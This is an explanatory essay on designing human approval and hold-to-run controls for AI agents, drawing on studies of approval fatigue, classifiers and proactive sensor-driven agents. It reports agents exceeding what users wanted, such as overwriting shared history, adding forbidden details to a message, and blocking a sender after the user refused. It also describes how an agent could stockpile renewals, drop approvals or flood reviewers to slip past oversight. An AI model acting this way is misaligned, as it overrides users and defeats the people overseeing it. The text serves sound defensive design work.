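Naveen Kaul of IBM, writing with Yubico, describes a design that could supply the missing screen. The identity company Auth0 sends a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" through a separate channel to the decision maker, who approves it by tapping a YubiKey. Kaul claims this clearly proves who authorised the action, but that holds only if the request appears on a device the agent cannot operate and the signature covers the text shown there. Otherwise, the tap proves only that someone touched the key while it signed something.

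### Users who want the agent to approve

Some users would rather not be asked for approval. A busy manager may want the agent to approve its own payments, and a trader may want to be able to blame the agent for a loss. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol strong if it works even when the user tries to hand approval to the agent, and weak if it works only when the user is honest.

The strength of the protection often depends on whether the user can copy the key. Owners of hardware wallets usually have a recovery seed, a secret that restores their keys if they lose the device. If a user entered the seed into software that the agent controls, the agent could sign without the wallet, and the bank would see the same valid signatures as before. A different key on the same wallet, one that never leaves the secure chip, would give strong protection if an attestation showed the bank that nobody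 can extract it.

Strong protection of the signing key changes who can be held responsible. The user can blame the agent for any payment if the agent could have had the key. If only the device could have signed, the user can still claim not to have read the request, but cannot claim that the agent approved it.

A user could also fit a small motor to press the wallet's button, much as Sydney's train drivers wedged the pedal with a flagstick. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude this from their model. They argue that the user could hardly deny knowing about the motor, which makes it easier to assign responsibility.

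Other delegation is open and legitimate. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents their own hardware-protected keys and a mandate, signed by the person, that limits what the agent may do. A service that accepted any signature from secure hardware as proof of a person would then mistake a legitimate agent for a person. Each message from the agent has one flag for "within the mandate" and another for "a human approved this specific action". If the agent sets the second flag, it must attach the person's signature. That signature uses the ordinary web standard, so it still needs a trustworthy display to prove that the person agreed to the action.

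### Proving that someone is still holding the control

Breckenridge and colleagues deal with single approvals, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their result. A signature proves that a person approved something at one moment, so a single signature supports only hold-to-confirm. To prove that a person is still holding the control, the device has to keep producing fresh signatures, each renewing a short lease.

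Signing the renewals isn't enough, because an agent that controls the computer can save them up. In the deletion example, the device produces a renewal every half second, and each renewal starts a two-second lease when it arrives, so the agent needs to deliver only one every two seconds. If the person holds the button for a minute, the device produces 120 renewals, and the agent can deliver 30 and save 90. After the person lets go, the agent can deliver those 90 at the same rate and extend the permission for another three minutes. Numbering the renewals wouldn't prevent this, because the agent can deliver them in order.

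The service can prevent it by sending a new random challenge every half second and measuring the lease from the time it sent the challenge. The device signs only while the person holds the button, so every challenge it signs must date from before the release. For a lease of length *L*, this gives

*release delay ≤ L*

however long the agent withholds the answers. A slow connection now shortens the permission instead of extending it. The lease has to be longer than the round trip, or it will lapse before the answer arrives. A release message can still stop the job sooner, unless the agent drops it.

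Each signature also has to identify the job. Otherwise, a person holding the button for a harmless file conversion could unknowingly keep a deletion running.

Current devices are poorly suited to signing frequent renewals. Countersign requires a biometric check for every signature and previewSign requires a touch, so a ten-minute job with renewals every half second would take 1,200 checks or touches. A better device would have two keys. The first would sign the person's approval of the job, given once by fingerprint while the device displayed the full text. The second would then sign renewals while a button stayed down. The button would have to be physical because accessibility software could press an on-screen one. A hardware wallet seems the closest existing fit, if its maker allowed an app to keep signing while a button was down.

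The first signature would prove identity and assent, but the renewals would prove only that something was pressing the button. That pressure could come from an unconscious person, as on the Waterfall train. The device could request another fingerprint every 30 seconds or so, much as Sifa requires train drivers to release the pedal. The repeated fingerprints would also show whether the person had handed the button to someone else.

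### What a valid proof leaves open

The service chooses which actions need approval, and signatures don't protect against actions it leaves off the list. The service also has to describe each action accurately, because a person could validly sign the shell command with the empty variable or the email that sends the auditor raw invoice rows.

A sequence of approvals can go wrong even if each one is genuine. Suppose a person approves backing up a database and then deleting the original. An agent that controls the connection can drop the approval for the backup and deliver only the one for the deletion. Breckenridge and colleagues leave it to the application to handle such cases. In this example, the second request could read "delete the original only if the backup is complete", and the service would have to check that condition itself.

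The biggest gap is that a valid signature doesn't show that the person understood the request, or even read it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, and Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that a strong protocol could provide evidence of it, though only of approval and not of due attention. Pollishetty and Cargill tested their gateway against an attacker who floods the approver with requests. With a simulated human approver, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though the gateway showed the correct action and a passkey signed it.

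## How well people judge what they enable

Much of the evidence on how well people judge approval requests comes from coding agents, which ask for permission often enough for researchers to count how people answer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large study of those answers to explain why its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking most users to approve each action.

### One dangerous command in each session

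According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

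The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which replaces the person with a classifier (a model that allows or blocks each action), blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue probably explains most of the fall from 17% to 5%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

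Another reason for caution is that Anthropic built the classifier and used the study to justify a decision about its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer whose database was at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

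As with OpenAI's confirmation recall, a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The same article describes 52 actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

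Anthropic therefore called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% figure unless someone who knows the system and has only a few changes to read does much better than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. The study didn't test such a person.

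### What users do at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier article. This rate does not by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so people evidently read some of what an agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

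Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The rule covered every shell command for 5% of users. Another 43% had allowed all Python programs or something similar, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so the realistic alternative to a classifier in those sessions was no review.

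Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, the sample included only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests, interviewing 18 and surveying another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

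Most respondents (76.6%) also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, they are scrutinizing roughly the right actions. But people tend to overestimate how careful they are, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that should have stood out.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some described confirmed harm, and others described attacks or weaknesses that could cause it. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (some reports had both problems). Where the reports showed whether the harm was recoverable, 40% of it was not.

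People are more likely to write about a wiped disk than about a deletion they stopped in time, so these reports cannot show how often reviewers fail. They do suggest that the most common failure of review is that nobody reviews. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218, so both were also more frequent causes than poor review.

Auto mode later became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, starting on 14 August. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. Administrators at large organisations would receive an email before their default changed. Users who want manual approval now have to select it.

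### Activity without scrutiny

Some people actively check an agent's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write code for six short Python tasks. Some of the code was correct, some visibly failed the supplied tests, and the rest had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing.

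Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers' breakdown of the 71 tasks shows that hardly anyone had simply accepted the code.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
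| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its own work would reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the balance would not be zero. Across all the tasks, five participants ran checks that produced evidence of an error but did not recognise what it meant.

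Time spent on a task reliably distinguished the people who found a defect from those who missed it, but gaze and heart rate did not. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This is a problem for any control that infers attention from activity. For example, OpenAI's watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive, so it could have interrupted the people who were reading most carefully.

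These participants were reviewing finished code at their own pace, which differs from deciding on a pending command. Detection also varied by task, from 8% to 75%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects they met and beginners 17%, although there were only seven and six of them. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Attention as a limited budget

If scrutiny falls as requests accumulate, each harmless request that a harness sends to a person uses up some of the attention a dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a simple model. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of requests they have received so far, and *C*, the number they can handle before they tire:

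*chance of catching it = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. The chance of a catch falls to 70% by the 40th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day and ten of them are dangerous. A filter selects which actions go to the reviewer, and the rest run without review. The action counts are invented, but the catch rates follow from Turan's formula, assuming the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue.

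| Requests sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Sending only ten requests keeps the reviewer fresh but lets four dangerous actions run without review. If all 100 are sent, the reviewer sees every dangerous action but gets tired and misses nearly half of them. The middle allocation does best, even though one dangerous action bypasses review.

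Turan ran the model on 125 mostly difficult actions and again found that sending every action to the reviewer let more dangerous ones through than sending only some. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was sent. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the harness sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. If it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

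Turan chose the model's curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and the advantage of sending fewer requests follows directly from that choice. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is far too generous, because Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early in a session. At that rate, a reviewer who received the 40 requests in the table would catch at most 1.5 of the dangerous actions. Sending fewer requests keeps reviewers attentive, but that achieves little if even fresh reviewers catch so few dangerous actions.

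### Does holding a control keep people attentive?

The argument for a held control is that it prevents the easiest form of inattention, which is walking away. Someone who has to hold a button throughout a deletion stays there and may notice that the folder name is wrong.

Whether people notice what they are enabling is an empirical question. The objection is that holding a control ensures only that someone is present. The driver at Waterfall was unconscious, but a healthy person can also hold a button while thinking about something else, and pressing it may become as automatic as clicking "Approve".

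None of these studies tested a held control with an agent, so they bear on this dispute only indirectly. On balance they support the objection. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were present, busy and confident, and still missed most of the silent defects. When they did catch one, they had usually run a targeted check, such as trying a charge with an equal refund. Such a check is hard to do with one hand on a button, though a foot pedal would leave both hands free.

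Even an attentive person can't read the name of every file when an agent deletes 212,000 of them in ten minutes, or about 350 a second. The person holding the control can judge only a summary, such as the folder and the number of files, so the harness has to include the likely signs of trouble in that summary.

An enabling button might well make users feel safer without helping them catch more mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three permission designs and found that people felt highly in control under all of them, including the one under which they blocked the fewest unwanted actions.

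### Planted errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes checking whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether they notice. A miss could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. This is a position paper and reports no trial of its own, but Anthropic's experiment was in effect a planted-error test with one error per person.

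The same method could test a held control. Partway through a long deletion, the harness would show a batch of files from the wrong folder, which it would never delete. Letting go would count as a catch. Researchers could assign some people to hold a control and others to approve each batch, and vary when the false batch appeared. If holding keeps people attentive, the share who let go should be as high in the ninth minute as in the first. If it only keeps them at the control, that share should fall, much as the testers' catch rate did. The researchers would also have to count how often people let go when nothing was wrong.

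A firm that plants errors to check its reviewers can learn little about one person from a single error, because even a good reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five. That reviewer would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so a run of misses is a fair reason to step in.

Planted errors might also make people more alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. They call the pattern suggestive, and the second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, the effect of catching an error wears off quickly, and a firm would have to plant errors often to keep people alert.

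Planting errors frequently has drawbacks. Each planted error uses up some of the reviewer's budget, in Turan's terms. With a held control, it also interrupts real work, because a reviewer who correctly lets go stops a genuine job. The harness should therefore plant errors only where the job can safely stop and restart. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure people are judged by tends to lose its value. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

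### Fewer and weightier requests

Turan's model and the 39% rejection rate for plans both suggest asking people less often, and about more important things. A hold-to-run control would also lead designers to do this, since nobody would accept having to hold it for ten minutes for every routine job.

Yan partly tested this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised a simulated agent through one day of emails, a trip to the airport and related errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group had to review every action. For another, a model had already allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private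 data.

| Design | People | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User sets rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

Where the model reviewed actions first, 7 of the 10 requests were for actions nobody had asked for, compared with 7 of 18 where people had to approve every action. Although the requests were fewer and more consequential when the model reviewed first, people blocked slightly fewer of the unwanted actions, a difference that may be due to chance.

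The users' own rules did worst, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. Some may have wanted the lounge pass. But in 56 cases the participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take the action, and in 24 of these they approved it when asked during the day.

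Yan's experiment cannot rule out a benefit over a working week, because eighteen requests are too few to tire many people. No real money was involved, and Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, although the original random sample gave a similar result. The difference between the rules group and the group with model review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the experiment shows that sending people a short list of questionable actions doesn't by itself make them refuse.

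Another way to ask users less often is to delay the decision until they can see the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or rejects them together. On 112 routine tasks, they report, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions. This suits file edits, which can wait. It can't reverse a payment or keep a password from an agent that has already read it, so YoloFS still asks before sensitive reads. Reviewing a large batch of changes at the end of a session also poses the same problem as the silent defects, because everything may look fine.

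### Sharing the work with a classifier

A person and a classifier could check the same action, so that each can catch mistakes the other makes. Anthropic's figures show how much the person would have added in its experiment. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two caught, and the remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved |
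|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either the person or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were a weaker backup than their overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

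Almost all the benefit of the classifier would be lost if the person could overrule it and answered as the testers did, because only the 137 commands that both had caught, 13% of the total, would stay blocked. A warning would presumably make people more careful than the testers, who had none. But in Yan's experiment, where a model had passed all seven unrequested actions to the user for a decision, people still approved 46% of them.

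Claude Code limits users' ability to overrule blocks on some actions. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic explains that in other cases the agent may ask the user directly after a block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. An agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions can therefore end up being reviewed by the user, although human reviewers did worse in Anthropic's own study. If no user is available, Claude Code ends the process instead, which seems the better rule for high-impact actions even when a user is available.

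People may be more useful for questions the classifier can't answer. In auto mode's misses on real sessions, the difficulty was usually in determining what the user had agreed to, which the user knows better than any model. Users can answer "Did you mean to delete the shared copies as well?" more easily than they can judge whether a line of shell code is dangerous.

With a hold-to-run control, the harness can give both of them a veto:

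*action runs = classifier allows it **and** person is holding the control*

The classifier checks every call, and fatigue doesn't affect it, even by the 3,000th. The person sees the folder, the number of files and the purpose of the job, and releases the button if the job isn't what they meant. Holding the button must never override a block, because that would put the person's decision above the check that caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

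## What changes when sensed context starts the action

In most of the examples so far, the agent acted because someone had asked it to. Some newer agents instead monitor a camera or a stream of readings and infer that something needs doing. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proactive robots from conventional ones by where the task comes from. A conventional robot receives a task and uses its sensors to work out how to do it. A proactive robot receives only a standing role, with permissions and limits, and must infer whether there is a task at all. For example, a kitchen assistant might have to recognise that a pot is about to boil over.

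### Agents that nobody has to ask

Homes have long had simple systems that act on sensed context. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test for smart-home agents, includes a request to turn off the hall light and change the living room volume after fifteen minutes without movement in the kitchen. A person chose the condition and the actions beforehand, so nobody gives a command when the light goes off.

*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that receives video and sound from smart glasses and earphones. A model scores the user's need for help from 1 to 5, and at 3 or above the agent calls tools without being asked. For instance, when a user approaches a bus stop, the agent can check the timetable and use a ride-booking app. Another wearable system, *VitalAgent* (2026), monitors heart signals and raises an alert at signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

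In public buildings, the person who sets off the agent may be a stranger. *A Scenario-Knowledge-Driven Pipeline for Just-in-Time Assistance* (2026) mentions a ticket-kiosk system that infers from changes in people's facial expressions that they want help. Robots can respond to what people do with objects. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026), when a person puts a peeler on a table, a robot arm moves the potato onto the cutting board.

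*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) reserves its highest level of proactivity for robots that have no stated goal and must infer what people need from past interactions. The paper argues that only this level fully spares people the effort of delegating. At this level, robots also act without the human command that earlier sections assumed.

### How often they act when they shouldn't

The best version of ContextAgent judged correctly whether to act in 89.4% of test cases. It acted unnecessarily in 9.1% and failed to act when it should have in 1.3%. Because the 9.1% is a share of all cases, the error rate among cases that called for no action must have been higher. When the agent chose the right tools, it filled in all their details correctly only 45.9% of the time. Most of the cases were written descriptions generated by a language model. On a smaller set with real video and sound, one version's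 accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.0%.

The same group later recorded 92 hours of daily life from 20 volunteers with wearable cameras. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the comparison agents often offered help as soon as they detected a product, a menu or a transit sign, whether or not the wearer was interested in it.

Errors per minute are more informative for an agent that is always on. When Yang, Liang and colleagues gave systems a standing role and played them videos, GPT-6 made 1.32 responses a minute, or about 79 an hour, that didn't match any moment annotators had marked as needing a response. Their own system made 0.18 a minute, or about 11 an hour. Another system made fewer still, but it also missed almost everything that needed a response. Some unmatched responses may still have been useful, because the count depends on what the annotators marked.

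For *HALO* (2026), Pei, Wang and colleagues had 20 people judge 8,000 responses from ten models. The models acted as agents with simulated email, calendar and wallet apps instead of sensors, but no user had asked them for help. The best model's responses were acceptable 72.88% of the time. Of all rejected responses, 61.20% came too early or went too far. In one case, a stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved this restriction but still added a name, a location and a request to the message.

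In the robot-arm study, an explicit instruction made the arm more likely to act when it should have done nothing. Across 60 trials in which doing nothing was the only correct response, the arm acted in 23.3% when it responded to events alone and in 50.0% when it also had an instruction. Presumably, an instruction to move something pushes the model to find something to move. When a correct action existed, the arm did about equally well with and without an instruction. The case for treating sensed triggers differently from commands therefore depends less on the model's choices than on what the people around it know.

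### What a command supplies

A warehouse manager who types "open the loading door" shows that she wants it open at that moment, whereas a camera image of a van shows only that a van is there. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) separates detecting that help may be relevant from deciding whether to intervene. A command largely settles both questions, but a sensor reading settles at most the first.

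When the manager starts the action herself, she is also waiting for a particular door to open, so she will probably notice if the wrong one does. When a camera starts the action, the first sign of a mistake may be missing stock. A stop button then helps even less, because hours could pass before anyone notices. An approval request also arrives without warning, so the person has to work out which door it concerns and why it might need opening before judging the request.

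The manager may also be absent, since a camera keeps working after everyone has gone home. If the harness reaches her at home, she may have to decide using only the image that misled the agent.

A rule written in advance preserves some deliberate human control. The person who sets "open the door when the van arrives" has made a deliberate decision, but each day the door opens only if a sensor detects the van. By the time the sensor gets this wrong, that person may have forgotten the rule.

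### A camera and a loading door

Suppose an agent watches a camera and opens a loading door when it detects a delivery. The figures here are illustrative. The agent checks the camera every 10 seconds for 16 hours a day, or 5,760 times. In 0.1% of the checks with no delivery, it detects one anyway, which causes about 5.8 false triggers a day. One real delivery arrives each day, and the agent detects it 95% of the time.

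*share of triggers that are right = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 5.76) ≈ 14%*

When there is no delivery, the agent's checks are right 99.9% of the time. Yet about six of every seven times it opens the door, there is no delivery, because each day it has thousands of chances to open the door by mistake and only one to open it correctly.

| Situation | False triggers a day | Correct triggers a day | Share that are right |
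|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5.8 | 0.95 | 14% |
| False rate of 0.01% | 0.58 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Checks only in the hour when the delivery is due | 0.36 | 0.95 | 73% |
| Twenty deliveries a day | 5.7 | 19 | 77% |

Limiting the hours helps more than making the detector ten times better, and takes almost no effort. Requiring two positive checks in a row would help even more if errors were independent, cutting the false rate to one in a million, or about one false trigger every six months. But a detector that mistakes a stack of pallets for a van will probably make the same mistake ten seconds later, so the errors are unlikely to be independent.

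An estimate of 5.8 false triggers a day is not especially pessimistic. At 0.18 unmatched responses a minute, the system built by Yang, Liang and colleagues would produce about 173 in 16 hours, although a camera with one narrow job should do better than a general assistant.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the trigger does. *PRISM* (2026) proposes that the confidence an agent needs before intervening should depend on the costs of a false alarm and a missed opportunity. In the simplest case, the agent should act only if

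*chance of being right > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)*

If opening the door to nobody, or to a thief, is 50 times as bad as keeping a driver waiting, the agent needs to be 98% sure that a driver is there before it opens the door. If it only sends the manager a message, and an unnecessary message is a tenth as bad as a missed delivery, it needs to be only 9% sure. The same camera is therefore reliable enough for messaging her that a van may have arrived, but not nearly reliable enough for opening the door. Frequent false messages also contribute to approval fatigue.

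### Why a trigger can be wrong

Rain on the lens or a pair of headlights can make the camera detect a van that isn't there. Better equipment reduces this kind of sensor error. So does a second sensor, such as a pressure plate in the loading bay, if the two fail for different reasons. The timing of a reading matters too. When the robot arm queried the model every two seconds instead of waiting for the person to finish moving things, its share of appropriate responses fell from 95.0% to 27.5%, because it was planning from half-finished movements. Errors can also increase the number of requests people receive. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a system that missed some of the user's hand movements, lost track of which step they had reached, and repeatedly asked for confirmation.

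The agent can also detect the scene correctly but misread its meaning. A van may be in the bay only because the driver is turning round. A pressure plate wouldn't help, because it would detect the van too. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests phone agents, one agent wrongly inferred that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and started browsing without asking. Another asked for confirmation before acting on a message, and the user clearly refused. The agent then reinterpreted the message as spam and blocked the sender.

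More background information reduces such misreadings. One version of ContextAgent dropped from 87.4% to 80.6% accuracy without information about the user's habits and preferences. A delivery schedule would help in the same way with the loading door, but it can't show that the supplier telephoned an hour ago to cancel.

In the third case, someone arranges what the agent will sense. Prompt injection usually involves text in an email or a web page, but a camera can also pick up writing on a box, and a microphone can pick up a recorded voice. The 0.1% in the example would then be of little use, because it describes ordinary scenes and an attacker chooses both the scene and the moment. A second sensor makes the attack harder, but the person in front of the camera may be the one who would benefit from an open door.

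### The Midas touch

Designers of gaze interfaces faced a similar problem decades ago. *What You Look At Is What You Get* (Jacob, 1990) describes experiments at the US Naval Research Laboratory in which a computer tracked users' eyes with a camera and responded to where they looked. In one, users selected ships on a map by looking at them.

People move their eyes constantly in order to see, and they expect to be able to look at a thing without consequences. With the obvious design, which treats the eyes as a mouse, they select whatever they look at and set off a command each time. Jacob compared this to King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold. Ideally the computer would respond only when the user wanted it to, but Jacob concluded that looking and choosing "are impossible to distinguish in general".

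Jacob tried two remedies. In the first, the user looks at a ship and presses a button. In the second, called dwell, the user keeps looking at the ship for a set time. Dwell was more convenient, and a dwell time of 150 to 250 milliseconds worked very well when a wrong selection was trivial to undo. For example, if the computer displayed details of the wrong ship, the user only had to look at the right one. Jacob used the button for selections that were harder to undo.

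The problem persists more than thirty years later. In *GazeBlend* (2025), people operated a mobile device with their eyes, and an average of 41.39% of selections on a home screen were false when they used dwell alone. The figure fell to 21.37% when eye gestures replaced dwell for moving between screens. *Eyes on Many* (2026) describes a now common arrangement for headsets, in which users pick a target with their eyes and confirm it by pinching their fingers.

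### Which signals can permit an action

The same confusion arises with any signal that people give off in the course of doing something else.

| What the agent senses | What it might propose | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks at the word "Open" | Opening the loading door | They are reading the screen |
| A phone comes near the lock | Unlocking the front door | Its owner is walking past |
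| Someone says "thanks" | Sending the payment it has just described | They are thanking a colleague |
| A face looks frustrated | Taking over a booking | The person is concentrating |

Any of these signals can reasonably trigger a proposal, but none can permit a high-impact action, because the person may not have decided anything. A signal can count as permission only if the person would rarely produce it for another reason and knows, when giving it, what it will permit. Pressing a button beside a screen that says "Open loading door 2" can meet both conditions. Saying "thanks" meets neither, since people say it all day and may not have heard the agent's last sentence.

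Inferred mood is the weakest of the four. The person may not know that the agent is reading their face, and if so, they cannot withhold the signal. *Proactive Computing* (2026) warns that models trained on limited groups of people may work poorly for those with different bodies, behaviour or cultures. If someone's face moves very little or a great deal, the agent could then infer agreement more or less often than it would for other people, even though that person never decided to agree.

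Better predictions can justify acting without asking when an action is easy to undo, and Jacob's short dwell relies on this argument. For high-impact actions, asking the manager is still useful even if the agent could predict with 99.9% accuracy that she would agree. She may know something the agent doesn't, such as the cancelled delivery, and asking gives her a chance to use that knowledge. An attacker can also try to fake the context that the agent infers from its sensors.

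The need for an action is separate from permission to take it. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a calendar entry for a trip might lead an agent to check the user's supplies and spending rules. The findings can justify a reminder without permitting a purchase.

### When looking is the only practical input

Some people can't press a separate button. Jacob noted in 1990 that the most frequent users of live eye input were quadriplegic people who could use only their eyes. A harness that never accepted gaze as permission would protect them from accidents, but it would also take away control that other people have, such as opening their own front door without help.

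But permission depends on how deliberate the signal is, and people can give deliberate signals with almost any part of the body. *The interplay of user preference and precision in different gaze-based interaction methods* (2025) tests designs in which the user looks at a target and then nods or turns their head towards it. Some people with limited movement can confirm by voice. Riou, Schwab and Berard (2025) studied an eyes-only method in which the user's gaze has to cross a trigger instead of resting on it (dwell). The eyes can then rest elsewhere without selecting anything, and novices did about as well as with dwell. For a front door, the harness could place the trigger away from the request and anything else the user needs to read.

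Some signals that Jacob rejected may also suit high-impact actions better than they suited his maps. He wanted a fast, natural interface, and ruled out blinking because users would have to think about when they blinked. He also found no use for a dwell longer than three quarters of a second on its own, partly because people don't normally look at one spot for that long. When the action is unlocking a door to the street, having to think is an advantage, and an unusually long look is better evidence of a decision than a glance.

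Neither blinking nor dwell is safe as the only signal. In *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (1991), Jacob reported that his equipment could not distinguish a blink from a loss of tracking caused by glare. Riou and colleagues point out that dwell reduces the Midas touch problem without removing it, because a user who looks at something for too long can still select it by accident. The false selection rates in *GazeBlend* also varied widely between people, so an average is a poor predictor of one user's rate. A harness could measure each person's rate on harmless actions, such as switching on a lamp, before it accepts the same signal for the front door.

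## Combining a sensed trigger with a held control

A camera can show an agent that a van has arrived, and a held button can show that somebody is willing to let the loading door open. A harness that needs both should run the action only when four conditions hold at once:

*action runs = trigger is fresh **and** action lies within what the person saw **and** hold has been continuous **and** context still fits at the moment of action*

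Suppose the warehouse manager is holding a control whose screen reads "Open loading door 2 once, for the bakery's van, before 06:40".

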